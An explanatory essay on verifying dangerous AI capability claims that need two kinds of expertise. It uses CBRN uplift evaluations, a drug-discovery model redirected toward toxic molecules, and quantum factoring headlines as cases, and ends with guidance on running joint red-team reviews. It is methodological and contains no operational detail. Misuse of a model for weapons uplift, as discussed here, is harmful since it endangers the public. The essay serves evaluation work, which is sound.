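# Verifying dangerous capability claims that need two kinds of expertise

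## Why a claim between two fields can escape both

A dangerous capability claim is a statement that an AI system, or a person using one, can do something that could cause serious harm. AI companies make such claims about their own models, and outside testers, academic researchers and journalists make them too. Other people deny these claims, and their denials need checking just as much.

Checking many of these claims takes two kinds of expertise. If the claim is that an AI system can break a widely used cipher, machine-learning specialists must establish what the system produced, and cryptanalysts, who study how to break codes, must judge whether it threatens the cipher in practice. The claim that a chatbot would let an untrained person make a dangerous organism is an inference from test answers, which machine-learning researchers know how to score, to lab work, which biologists know how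 to judge. The claim that an AI system can find or hide a flaw in a chip is an inference from a design file to a manufactured part, where only a hardware security specialist can tell whether the flaw would matter.

In each case somebody infers a conclusion in one field from a result in the other. This inference is the joining step. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes to catastrophe, notes that the significance of any test depends on whether the tested abilities carry over to the environments, tools and permissions of the real case. The inference can overstate or understate what a system can do. A strong score on a reasoning test does not establish that a system can plan or carry anything out, while several middling abilities may be effective together in a suitable workflow.

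The joining step also depends on a threat model, meaning the stated assumptions about who the attacker is, what they have and what they want. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models, holds that nobody can define a dangerous capability without one. The same test score might mean that a model would help a beginner a good deal but wouldn't help a professional who already knew the material.

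### How a fault survives two competent reviews

Suppose a report says that a model did well on a virology test and concludes that a novice with the model would do better in a laboratory. A machine-learning reviewer checks that the testers ran the model properly, that the answers had not leaked into its training data and that the scoring was fair. A biologist checks that the questions are accurate and that the laboratory task is worth worrying about. Both approve the report, but neither has asked whether a model that answers these questions correctly makes a novice more likely to succeed at the task. The machine-learning reviewer sees that as a question about biology, and the biologist sees it as a question about what AI tests measure. Readers see that both reviewers approved and assume that the whole report has been checked.

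Often the only fault is a word that means different things in the two fields. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) warns that similar terms may conceal incompatible concepts, measurement practices and standards of evidence. Cryptanalysts may call a cipher broken when an attack beats trying every key, even if the attack would take longer than the age of the universe, but a newspaper reader takes "broken" to mean that strangers can read the messages. A result against a reduced-round version of the AES cipher is easy to misread in this way. The paper describes BLAZE, a research system that combines a knowledge base with specialised AI agents and treats every transfer between fields as a scientific claim that could turn out false. For each transfer, it records the assumption in the source field, the mapping to the target field, the mismatch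 between concepts, the evidence the target field would require and a test that would reject the transfer. Experts from both fields have the final say, and the agents cannot settle a disagreement by majority vote. The paper says that reliable transfer across fields in general remains unproven.

Evaluations tend to recruit each kind of expert separately. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and uplift, the improvement in a person's performance that comes from access to an AI system. Its organisers recruited 46 technical experts, most of whom qualified through a doctorate or weapons experience, and 32 operational experts, who knew how terrorists and organised criminals work. Neither group's criteria required one person to have both kinds of knowledge. This is a sensible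 way to recruit, but the study's design then has to connect what the two groups know.

### Why careful specialists leave the joining step alone

Expert arrogance is an easy explanation for why these claims go unchecked. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2019) describes people competent in one field who pass judgement in another, such as Linus Pauling, a great chemist who promoted vitamin C as a treatment for cancer. The problem is worst with what Ballantyne calls hybridized questions, where the evidence, the skills to weigh it, or both come from more than one field. One example is the question of what killed the dinosaurs, which draws on palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. Whether a test score implies a real danger is also a hybridized question.

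Trespassers may excuse themselves by thinking that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, that their own evidence already settles the matter, or that their skills transfer. Ballantyne finds that these excuses rarely hold, and he draws on a century of psychology about whether skills transfer. In one experiment, schoolboys who had learned how water bends light adjusted quickly when experimenters moved an underwater target to a new depth, but that was a small change. In another, people who had solved a puzzle framed as a medical problem failed to recognise the same puzzle when it was framed as a military one.

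Ballantyne advises experts either to acquire the second expertise or to hold confident opinions only on the parts of a question that lie within their own field. He also lets them speak conditionally: if the other field shows this, then that follows. This is good advice for one thinker, but it leaves a gap when two reviewers both follow it. The machine-learning reviewer writes that if the test captures what laboratory work demands, the model has the capability. The biologist writes that if the model does as well with real users as it did on the test, a novice would benefit. Both statements are modest and may well be true, but the step that joins the two fields appears only in their if-clauses, so neither reviewer has asserted it. An overconfident reviewer would at least have given an opinion on that step, which others could then challenge.

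For questions that can't be split between fields, Ballantyne suggests never trespassing alone, but having a colleague from the other field test the answer. He admits in a footnote that an outsider may be unable to tell whether the colleague's view is representative of the field, which is an old difficulty. *Mind the guardrails*, by Levy and Varley, is more lenient. It argues that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers think, though a justified trespasser must also be good at judging whom to defer to and how. The joining step requires some trespassing, so the useful part of this dispute is about the conditions for doing it well.

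### What an outsider can go on

Editors and regulators usually belong to neither field. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gives the standard treatment of their position, which he calls the novice/2-expert problem: two apparent experts disagree, and a layperson who cannot judge the subject has to decide which of them deserves more trust. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence the layperson might use:

- the arguments the experts give, including how well each answers the other;
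- agreement from further experts;
- appraisals of the experts by their peers, including formal credentials;
- the experts' interests and biases;
- their track records.

Interests are often the easiest to find out. Goldman cites research on cancer drugs in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. An editor can apply the same caution to a company's report on its own model. Track records may be the best evidence of all, because anyone can sometimes check later what only an expert can assess today. Almost nobody can calculate an eclipse a century ahead, but everyone can see on the day whether the astronomer was right.

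All this helps with each half of a two-field claim, but much less with the step that joins them. Goldman's experts disagree about one question, whereas the two reviewers in the virology example answered different questions and had nothing to dispute. Credentials certify mastery of a single field. A track record is useful only if the person has drawn this kind of inference before and events have shown whether it was right, and such a record is hard to find in a new area.

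Agreement is the most deceptive of the five here, and Goldman's mathematics shows why. Let H be the claim, and let X and Y be two people who endorse it. The odds a listener gives to H should rise by the factor

P(X endorses | H) / P(X endorses | not H) × P(Y endorses | X endorses, H) / P(Y endorses | X endorses, not H).

The left-hand ratio is the weight of X's opinion alone, and the right-hand ratio is what Y adds. If Y is just as likely to go along with X when H is false as when H is true, the right-hand ratio is 1 and Y adds nothing, however eminent Y is. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. A specialist who takes the other half of a claim on trust is close to being one on the step that joins the two halves. If both specialists do this, their agreement provides very little evidence for that step.

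The philosophy paper *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that laypeople will not reliably reach a better justified view by assessing the people who testify. This seems too pessimistic about conflicts of interest, which an editor can discover, but right about the joining step.

### Whether one person can cover both fields

The obvious remedy is to find someone who knows both subjects, but *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that such people will stay scarce. According to the paper, few practitioners combine deep knowledge of a profession with hard-to-codify judgement, familiarity with how AI fails and skill in designing evaluations, because of how expertise develops rather than a temporary market shortage.

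A less demanding standard comes from the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, who distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss it competently without being able to do it. In *Expertise Revisited I* (2015), they trace the idea partly to the years Collins spent among the physicists building LIGO, a gravitational-wave detector. In 2000 Collins argued with the project's director, Barry Barish, about whether the team had learned enough about noise from a 40-metre prototype to justify building four-kilometre instruments. Barish said the prototype had already reached the necessary noise level and the extra length would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a configuration the large instruments would need. It had not. Collins then asked whether some noise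 could depend on the configuration. "Of course," said Barish, but he argued that such noise was a technical nuisance and not a fundamental obstacle.

This dispute was about whether a result from a test rig carries over to the real thing. A joining step usually asserts that it does. Someone who could not have built either instrument found the weak point in the inference, though he did not settle the dispute.

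Collins needed nearly a decade of immersion among the physicists, starting in the mid-1990s, to acquire this skill well enough to pass as one of them in a question-and-answer test. The organisers had excluded mathematics from the test. Collins and Evans also warn that a clear explanation of a science can make readers feel they understand it when they do not. A biologist who has had an afternoon's briefing on language models probably has this false sense of understanding.

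It may be enough for one side to learn about the other's field. Collins and Evans discuss the Cumbrian sheep farmers whose land received fallout from Chernobyl. The farmers knew things about their sheep that government scientists needed. In their view, the scientists should have learned enough about sheep farming to absorb that knowledge, without the farmers having to become radiation scientists. The same reasoning supports joint review, in which specialists from both fields examine the same evidence and share responsibility for the step that connects their fields. At least one of them must understand the other's reasoning well enough to question it.

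The distinction does not settle which fields to bring in. A critical 2008 review in American Scientist of Collins and Evans's book *Rethinking Expertise* made this objection, and observed that their scheme works best when a single specialty is unquestionably relevant. Its counterexample was the litigation over Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, in which judges had to decide what place to give epidemiology, animal experiments, structural chemistry and the pooling of earlier studies. The need for operational experts alongside chemists and biologists suggests that a claim about AI and weapons can also come to involve more fields.

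### How much a joint review might catch

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that 30% of the errors in a large set of two-field claims lie in each field and 40% lie in the step that joins them. Each specialist catches 80% of the errors in their own field, none in the other field and 10% of the joining errors, independently of the other specialist. Two separate reviews then catch 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19% of the joining errors. Suppose also that a joint review does equally well within each field but catches 60% of the joining errors.

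| Location of the error | Share of all errors | Two separate reviews catch | A joint review catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| One field | 30% | 24% | 24% |
| The other field | 30% | 24% | 24% |
| Joining step | 40% | 7.6% | 24% |
| Total | 100% | 55.6% | 72% |

The gap of about 16 points equals the share of joining errors times the difference in how often the two methods catch them, or 0.40 × (0.60 − 0.19), so it depends on those assumptions. If only 10% of errors lay in the joining step, the gap would shrink to about 4 points. It would shrink almost as far if a joint review caught 30% of joining errors instead of 60%. The 80% figure does not affect the gap, provided that joint work does not distract the specialists from their own fields. If it does, their catch rate there could fall to about 53% before joint review lost its advantage.

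Under these numbers, better specialists can't replace the joint review. Two who caught every error in their own fields would still catch only 67.6% between them. Four separate reviewers, two from each field, would catch about 71% if they were all independent, nearly as much as the joint review, but Goldman warns against taking independence for granted. If all four accept the same convenient assumption about the joining step, and so catch the same 10% of errors there, the total is about 62%.

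Suppose a reader starts at even odds that the joining step is sound, and reviewers never object to a sound one. On the same figures, approval from two separate reviewers should raise the reader's confidence to only 55%, and approval from a joint review should raise it to 71%. For a question inside one field, approval from that field's specialist would raise it from even odds to 83%, so someone used to ordinary expert review will read far too much into the two separate approvals.

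### False alarms and missed dangers

The calculation counts every error alike, whether it leads people to accept a false claim of danger (a false alarm) or dismiss a true one (a missed danger). A review panel could catch most errors of one kind and hardly any of the other, and the total would not show the difference.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting choice as an evidence dilemma, in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. A false alarm harms several groups. Developers face delays, and their users lose out when a model refuses legitimate work. Organisations may replace sound systems in a hurry. A manufacturer can lose customers before anyone has examined the hardware, a risk familiar from Bloomberg's story about spy chips on server boards. Fewer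 people will listen to whoever raises the next alarm.

Missed dangers mostly harm outsiders, such as patients in an outbreak or people whose private records a thief can read. They seldom had any part in the decision, and they may not learn of it until the harm has happened. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Those companies accepted that a false alarm might burden them and their users in order to reduce the risk to everyone else.

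Reviewers lose little from any mistake made in combining their two halves of the assessment, because a specialist whose own half was correct can say so afterwards. Each specialist therefore has good reason to leave that step to the other, unless whoever commissions the review makes a named person responsible for it.

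## Writing the claim down so that each part can be tested

A named person can answer for the step that links a result to a danger only if someone has written that step down, and headlines usually leave it out. "AI can create chemical weapons" and "quantum computer cracks military-grade encryption" each combine a result that somebody obtained with a danger that nobody has observed. The checker's first job, which is almost clerical, is to rewrite the headline as a chain of separate statements, any of which could be false even if the earlier ones are true.

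### Building the chain

Working backwards is easiest. The checker first writes down the harm that the headline implies as a full sentence, with an attacker, a target and a result. The checker then writes down what would have to be true just before that, and repeats this step until the chain reaches something that somebody observed, such as a test score or a file that a program produced. For each statement, the checker records the field whose specialists can judge it, the evidence offered for it, and a finding that would refute it.

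If the first entry needs two fields of expertise, either the statement needs splitting again or it is the joining step, on which the joint reviewers should spend most of their time. If there is no evidence to enter, the checker should leave the space blank. A blank means that nobody has tested the statement, so it should not be read as either "true" or "false". If nobody can think of a finding that would refute a statement, as with "AI could help terrorists", the statement needs to specify an attacker, a task and an amount of help before anyone can check it.

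The chain also limits how confident anyone can be in the conclusion. If the statements are A₁ to Aₙ, the probability that all of them hold is

P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(Aₙ | A₁, …, Aₙ₋₁).

A reviewer who gives each of four statements an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain only 41%. But this arithmetic can make a danger look smaller than it is. If the reviewer splits one of the four statements into five pieces and, out of habit, gives each piece 80%, the result falls to 17% with no new evidence. The product also covers only one route to the harm, and an attacker may have others. The chain is therefore more useful for deciding what to test than for calculating a final probability.

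### What to ask, and in what order

1. What exactly was the target? The answer should name one cipher, organism or chip design, and not the family it belongs to.
2. Was the target full size, or did the researchers weaken or shrink it?
3. What was the baseline, meaning the best result available without the new system?
4. What did the result cost in time, money, equipment and failed attempts?
5. What must the attacker already have, such as skill, materials or access?
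6. What did the researchers measure, and what did they only predict?
7. Who could repeat the work, and has anyone done so?

Asking the questions in this order saves effort because many alarming stories fail at the second or third, which an editor can often answer from the original paper without a specialist. The fifth and sixth usually need the specialists. The order also helps with judging cost, which means little until the checker knows what the money bought and what the old method would have cost.

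### The 40,000 molecules

In 2020 Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug-discovery firm in North Carolina, was invited to tell a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons how people might misuse its software. Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and two outside colleagues set the firm's molecule generator to favour predicted toxicity, which it normally avoids, and published the result in 2022 as a commentary in Nature Machine Intelligence. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the generator proposed 40,000 substances in less than six hours, and the team decided not to test any of them.

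The press went further. Tech Brew's *Drug discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022) described software "spitting out deadly designs" and told readers that such algorithms could easily help develop bioweapons, although a toxic chemical is not a biological weapon. Written out as a chain, the story looks like this:

| Statement | Who can judge it | Evidence offered in 2022 | What would refute it |
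|---|---|---|---|
| The model can generate thousands of molecules that its own scoring rates as highly toxic | Machine-learning specialists | The team ran the model and counted them | An authorised repeat that fails |
| The predicted toxicity is real | Toxicologists and machine-learning specialists together | Predictions, and some known agents among the output | Poor predictions for well-studied substances kept out of the training data |
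| Someone could make the new molecules | Synthetic chemists | None | A confidential finding by chemists that the designs are impractical |
| An attacker could do more harm with them than without them | Specialists in weapons history and security | None | Evidence that they add nothing to what the attacker already has |

The team tested only the first statement. Nobody should test the second by making the molecules, so the table lists a substitute test that uses substances toxicologists already understand.

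There is some evidence of real toxicity. Ekins's slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, reproduce part of the commentary, which reports that the output included known chemical warfare agents that were absent from the training data. Those agents are certainly toxic, so the model did generate some dangerous molecules. But the team had steered it towards molecules resembling a known nerve agent, which makes it less surprising that the output included some of that agent's relatives. The presence of known agents also doesn't show how many of the new designs the model scored wrongly.

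Like the journalists, the researchers jumped from the top of the table to the bottom. They called their exercise a "computational proof of concept for making biochemical weapons" and wrote that they had turned their model into "a generator of likely deadly molecules". Chris Bassil, a cancer researcher, replied "Well, maybe" in Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions*. He pointed out that stability, raw materials and manufacturing capacity are all obstacles to turning a design into a working drug. These obstacles, he wrote, help explain why AI had not produced miracle cures, and would probably hold back miracle poisons too.

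Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, accepted the first statement as unremarkable, since anyone in the field knew that a program which avoids toxicity could be made to seek it. He disputed the other three. He argued that models of toxicity give a narrow view of what a substance will do in a body, and that no model could reliably predict whether making a molecule was feasible or affordable. Against the last statement, he argued that known chemical weapons are already lethal enough for anyone willing to use them, so a deadlier new molecule would bring an attacker hardly any closer to an atrocity.

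The evidence on whether someone could make the molecules has changed since 2022, so each entry in the table should carry a date. *Generative AI in structure-based drug discovery*, a review of software that designs medicines, still finds a gap in many cases between computer-generated structures and working compounds that chemists can make. Software has improved at a different task, planning how to make a given molecule. In March 2026 an expert group at the treaty body for chemical weapons, the OPCW (2026), reported that illicit synthesis had long required hands-on experience, controlled ingredients and specialised equipment, and that AI tools can now lower the technical barriers to planning. Better planning doesn't supply the ingredients or the equipment. The claim that it makes an inexperienced person more likely to succeed is separate and needs participant trials.

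According to Ekins's slides, the Swiss government laboratory behind the conference approved the paper before submission, and the editor and reviewers cut more details after the authors had censored themselves. The reviewers could see the withheld method during the review, but readers could not. Withholding it was sensible, but readers who cannot repeat the work have to rely on the authors and a few anonymous reviewers. That matters little here, because critics such as von Csefalvay did not doubt the first statement.

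The disagreement about regulation is largely about how much of the chain a policy needs evidence for. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Scientific American that new rules could be premature until someone showed that the technology could readily foster weapons development. In past weapons programmes, she said, what seemed possible in theory had often proved impossible in practice. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of AI in cancer drug discovery, locates the hazard in how easily the team redirected the model, and that hazard doesn't depend on whether any particular molecule is toxic. Each position is reasonable for a different kind of policy. The first statement is enough to justify a precaution that imposes little burden, such as the team's proposal to screen users before giving them access. A rule that would slow medical research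 needs evidence for the last two. The team stopped on purpose, so the lack of a synthesised molecule isn't evidence of a failed attempt to make one.

### The "military-grade" headline

In October 2024, the Tom's Hardware article *Chinese scientists use quantum computers to crack military-grade encryption* passed on a newspaper report about a Chinese-language paper by Wang Chao's team at Shanghai University. The team had used a D-Wave quantum annealer, a machine that searches for the best among many possible solutions to a problem. One target was RSA, a cipher that stays secure as long as nobody can split a very large number into its two prime factors.

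The size of the number should have stopped the headline. Press accounts disagree about it. *China breaks RSA encryption with a quantum computer, threatening global data security* (2025) gives 22 bits, while DigiCert (2024), a company that sells digital certificates, gives 50. The two figures probably come from two different methods. Willsch, Hanussek and colleagues (2024), in *The State of Factoring on Quantum Computers*, supply most of what is needed for a comparison:

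| Number | Length in bits |
|---|---|
| Shanghai result, lower press figure | 22 |
| Largest number factored directly on an annealer, as of 2024 | 23 |
| Shanghai result, higher press figure | 50 |
| Record on ordinary computers | 829 |
| RSA keys in use | 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 |

A bit is one binary digit, so each extra bit doubles the range of possible numbers. A 2,048-bit number is only 41 times as long as a 50-bit one but roughly 10⁶⁰¹ times as large. The baseline weakens the claim just as much, because anyone can factor a 22-bit number by trying the 309 primes below 2,048, and a laptop can factor a 50-bit number the same way in under a second.

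The "military-grade" label came from a different part of the work. According to a press report titled *China hacks encryption used in banking, military, crypto using quantum computers*, the team also attacked three ciphers called Present, Gift-64 and Rectangle. They share a general structure, the substitution–permutation network, with AES, whose strongest version is often called "military-grade". The label reached the headline because of this shared structure, although the team did not recover an AES key. This is why the first question on the list is about the target and not its family. Tom's Hardware even placed RSA in this family, an error a cryptographer would have noticed at once, because RSA works in an entirely different way.

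The remaining part is the joining step, the inference that a method that works on a small number will also work on a real key. Specialists in quantum hardware and in cryptanalysis have to judge it together, and it would fail if the resources needed rose too steeply with size. Willsch and colleagues tried three direct methods on D-Wave machines, using 337 problems with up to 22 unknown bits in the two factors. A random guess at l unknown bits succeeds with probability 2⁻ˡ. The researchers fitted their success rates to a curve of the form 2ᵇˡ, where b = −1 means the machine scales no better than guessing. One method had b = −1.1, slightly worse than guessing. The most promising method did better than guessing, but its success rate still seemed to fall exponentially, and it succeeded about once in 10,000 samples on the largest number it factored, 3,844,417.

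Suppose a method had b = −0.5. A 2,048-bit key with two equally long factors has 2,044 unknown bits, because the first and last bit of each factor must be 1. The machine would need about 2¹⁰²² runs, a number with 308 digits. No plausible improvement in the speed of each run would make a method that scales like this practical.

Those experiments don't cover every method. Willsch and colleagues list the Shanghai paper among attempts that first turn factoring into a problem about lattices (regular grids of points) and then give that problem to a quantum machine. This approach may need very few quantum bits, and researchers have used it on numbers of up to 100 bits. Members of the Shanghai team later reported 80 bits. Other researchers doubt that it scales, and Willsch and colleagues call the matter open. So the evidence against the headline is overwhelming for the keys in use in 2024, and a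 little weaker for what later versions of the method might do.

The denials also need to be split into separate claims. Schneier (2024), in *No, the Chinese Have Not Broken Modern Encryption Systems*, correctly wrote that the original news article "wasn't bad" but that others had taken it wildly out of proportion. He also wrote that cryptography "is safe, and will be for a long time". That forecast covers every method anyone might invent, so no flaw in the Shanghai paper could support it. DigiCert objected that an annealer cannot perform the general quantum computations needed to break modern encryption. This is a fair description of existing annealers, but Willsch and colleagues note that machines of this broad type could in principle match general-purpose quantum computers if engineers added features that most of them lack.

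### When a small demonstration matters

Small numbers can also give false comfort. Shor's algorithm, a method from 1994, would let a general-purpose quantum computer factor large numbers efficiently if the machine made no errors. Quantum computers have factored only tiny numbers with it, and Hackaday's *Why Haven’t Quantum Computers Factored 21 Yet?* (2026) offered this as reassurance for anyone worried about encryption. It argued that they factored 15 in 2001 and still could not factor 21 "without cheating", because the number of operations grows exponentially.

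Hackaday took its figures from a blog post by Craig Gidney, a quantum computing researcher who explains them differently. In *Why haven't quantum computers factored 21 yet?*, Gidney (2025) counted 21 of the demanding two-qubit operations in the circuit for factoring 15 and 2,405 in a circuit for 21, which is 115 times as many. Hackaday read this jump as a general rule for how the count grows with larger numbers, but it reflects how unusually easy 15 is to factor. Shor's algorithm consists mostly of a series of multiplications. For 15, six of the eight multiply by 1 and need no operations, another needs very few, and the last only swaps a few bits. Almost none of these shortcuts work for 21.

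The two readings have very different consequences. Theorists have proved that, on an ideal machine, the work Shor's algorithm requires grows only polynomially with the length of the number being factored. In simple versions, it grows roughly with the cube of the length, so going from 5 bits to 2,048 would multiply the work by about 69 million, a large increase but one that engineers can plan for. If every extra bit instead multiplied the work by 115, a dozen more bits would multiply it by more than 10²⁴, and nobody would need to worry about the algorithm.

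Forecasts from the record numbers are no better. In *Extrapolating quantum factoring*, Cook (2025) took 15 and 21 as records set about ten years apart and extended the trend. If the numbers grow by a fixed amount, a quantum computer won't factor a real key before the heat death of the universe. If their length in bits grows by a fixed amount, it will take 20,000 years. The forecasts differ this much because two points fit almost any curve. Gidney doesn't accept the second point, because as far as he knows every experiment that claimed to factor 21 relied on shortcuts that amount to knowing the answer beforehand. On April Fools' Day 2020 he mocked such records in *Factoring the largest number ever with a quantum computer*, and several people on Twitter took the post seriously.

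The annealer and Shor's algorithm differ in how the work needed grows with the size of the number, and why. For the direct annealing methods, the measured success rates seem to fall exponentially, and nobody has a theoretical reason to expect better at larger sizes. Shor's algorithm provably scales better, and the main obstacle is that real machines make errors. Gidney therefore advises watching error correction, which spreads each unit of information over many imperfect components, and in particular whether it becomes more reliable as engineers use more of them. Willsch and colleagues report that Google had passed this test on a 105-qubit chip by 2024. The test didn't involve factoring a number, but passing it was much better evidence of future danger than a 50-bit result from an annealer.

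Advances in theory can also increase the danger, without any new hardware. Before allowing for error correction, earlier circuits for Shor's algorithm generally needed about two qubits for each bit of the number being factored, but by 2024 three researchers had designed a circuit that needs fewer than one qubit per bit. A machine that could break a 2,048-bit key was still a long way off, since Willsch and colleagues estimated that it would need several million physical qubits.

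Anyone checking a small demonstration should therefore ask for results at several sizes, including the failures and the computing resources used at each size. Researchers don't always provide these. *Factoring semi-primes with (quantum) SAT-solvers* (2019) describes an annealing study in which researchers factored every suitable number up to 200,000 but published some statistics for only six of them, too few to judge how the method would scale.

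## Choosing reviewers and running a joint red team

When a claim is written out as a list of connected statements, the organiser of the review can use the list to recruit reviewers. The organiser writes a person's name beside each statement and looks for someone to check any that have no name. Listing professions instead would be too imprecise. Suppose a company reports that its model has found an attack on a particular lattice-based cipher and that criminals could use the attack to read private messages.

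| Statement | Who can judge it | A tempting wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| The model found the attack without a person supplying the main idea | A machine-learning specialist who can read the full logs | One who sees only the final answer |
| The attack works on this cipher | Someone who has attacked lattice-based ciphers | A cryptographer who works on other kinds of cipher |
| With the model's help, criminals could carry it out on full-size keys (the joining step) | Both of these specialists together | Either one alone |
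| Products in use contain the cipher in a vulnerable form | An engineer who builds encryption into products | An academic who studies ciphers on paper |

"Cryptographer" covers people who design ciphers, people who attack them, and people who prove that a protocol is secure as long as its ciphers are. Someone eminent in one of these areas may never have worked on lattices. An editor can usually find out by asking candidates which of these statements they would sign on their own and whom they would call about the others. If three candidates name the same person outside the group, that person belongs on the panel.

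For *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights preferred technical experts whose doctorate was closely related to the weapon, such as an organic chemist for a chemical agent. They distinguished less between radiological and nuclear plans. Decades of technical work at a reactor could qualify someone for either, and the two panels largely overlapped. The study had 67 experts in all, eleven fewer than the sum of its panels, which is consistent with the same eleven people sitting on both.

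Expertise in the exact subfield may matter more for checking work than for producing it. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an exercise that paired five biologists with language-model experts. The teams had 16 hours to plan the defence of a crop against an engineered disease, a harmless stand-in for a weapons task. Two of the biologists were plant pathologists and three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The specialists were better at catching small technical problems, such as a trade-off between resistance genes that the model had failed to mention. In its wider testing, Anthropic also observed that people who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while others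 carried them forward. Five teams is a very small sample. If the pattern holds, though, a generalist with a good model could reasonably attempt a task but would be a poor choice to review the result.

At least one member of the panel must be able to question both the machine-learning specialist and the cryptanalyst, and notice when they mean different things by "it works". This person doesn't rule on either field. Murphy's *Two Black Boxes* describes a programme that tried to train such people by taking mid-career national-security professionals to the Bay Area for a week to learn about AI. A week is far shorter than the decade Collins spent among physicists, but it may be enough to teach someone to ask what tools the model had during a test.

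Red teams don't seem to have this mix of expertise by default. *Organization Matters* (2025) reports interviews with 17 people in or close to red teaming in China. Only one was a domain expert, in risk and crisis management. The others were internal and outsourced testers, engineers, product managers and academics. The sample can't show how common domain experts are, but it is consistent with testing being mostly a technical job. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues for teams that combine technical staff with people from other fields. Technical staff are best placed to find weaknesses in a model, but other failures come from the organisation around it and the setting in which people use it.

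### The working order

1. Each reviewer reads the same evidence and writes down a judgement alone, including one on the joining step.
2. The reviewers meet to discuss the joining step.
3. One or two people, named in advance, try to refute what the meeting concluded.
4. The organiser reports the original judgements, any changes to them and the dissent that remains.

Writing comes first as a protection against deference. Once a famous cryptanalyst has spoken, everyone else's opinion is partly that person's opinion. If the errors of n reviewers are equally large and have an average correlation of ρ, then averaging their judgements is only as good as averaging those of

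n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent reviewers. With ρ = 0.5, five reviewers are worth 1.7 independent ones, and twenty are worth 1.9. With ρ = 0.2, the original five are worth 2.8. Keeping five people apart for a day is therefore a better use of money than recruiting fifteen more.

Each reviewer's written judgement has to cover the joining step, even if the reviewer feels unqualified to judge it. Otherwise everyone will write "if this step works" and leave it unassessed. Reviewers can say that their confidence is low, and they should name a finding that would change their minds. Hiding information that might sway them also helps. In the Amazon study, the experts didn't know which plans came from people with access to the model, and the scoring sheets in *FUSE* didn't include model names. All this takes time, but in an emergency half a page from each reviewer would be enough.

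### How far apart reviewers will be

Two recent studies found very different levels of agreement among experts. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot answers to mental-health prompts using a shared rubric. They measured agreement by the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and close to 0 when one rater's score tells you little about another's. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 depending on what was being rated, well below the 0.40 that researchers usually treat as the minimum. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a mistake would be worst. In *FUSE*, three experts in chemical and biological safety scored 50 harmful responses and 50 tests of a model's defences, and their agreement was 0.853 and 0.912.

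The most likely explanation is that they were answering different kinds of question. In interviews, one psychiatrist put safety first, another put keeping the person engaged first, and the third gave most weight to culture. Their ideas of good treatment were each coherent but incompatible with one another. Whether a text contains dangerous information is closer to a matter of fact. The step between fields is probably more like the psychiatrists' question, since nobody has a direct measurement and each specialist falls back on professional habit. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points to wide disagreement even among biosecurity specialists about how much risk AI adds. An organiser should therefore expect fair agreement on the statements within a field and much less on the step between fields.

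Adding reviewers won't necessarily fix this. Some of the psychiatrists were consistently harsher than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale, and Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging hides such differences. Among Anthropic's chemistry reviewers, two gave the model 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning its help was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's. A third gave it 0, meaning it was a very weak assistant. The mean is 2, the score for a model that saves an expert meaningful time, but none of the three judged it that way. The median is 3, which hides the third reviewer's objection. That chemist may work in a branch where the model is weak, or may have used it badly, but readers could tell which only from a written reason. Anthropic did plot each expert's score separately, so readers can at least see the split.

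### The meeting and the attempt to refute it

The meeting should begin with the widest gap between the written judgements. In the Amazon study, the organisers brought in an adjudicator if two experts differed by three points on an 11-point scale, or by 30 points on a percentage, and then averaged all the scores. Averaging makes the result steadier but doesn't explain the gap, which is the purpose of meeting in a joint review. It can help for each specialist to explain the other's half of the argument until the other accepts the explanation. If they can't, they have probably found where the step joining the two halves is weak.

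Amazon's technical and operational experts each estimated how likely a whole plan was to succeed, and the study compared the lower of the two panels' average estimates with its threshold. This rule guards against false alarms, because both panels must think success likely enough, but it could also hide a danger if one panel is wrongly pessimistic about an attacker's chances. Having two panels was still worthwhile, because a panel of chemists alone would have detected no benefit from the model in the chemical plans, while the operational experts saw a benefit when people used the model to revise an existing plan.

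People who have just reached an agreement are badly placed to attack it, so the organiser should appoint someone else to try to refute it. If the panel has found a danger, the refuter looks for an obstacle that everyone overlooked; if not, the refuter looks for another route to the harm. The refuter needs the same access as the panel. Someone assigned to object may make only a token effort, so the organiser should appoint a person who really doubts the panel's conclusion if one can be found.

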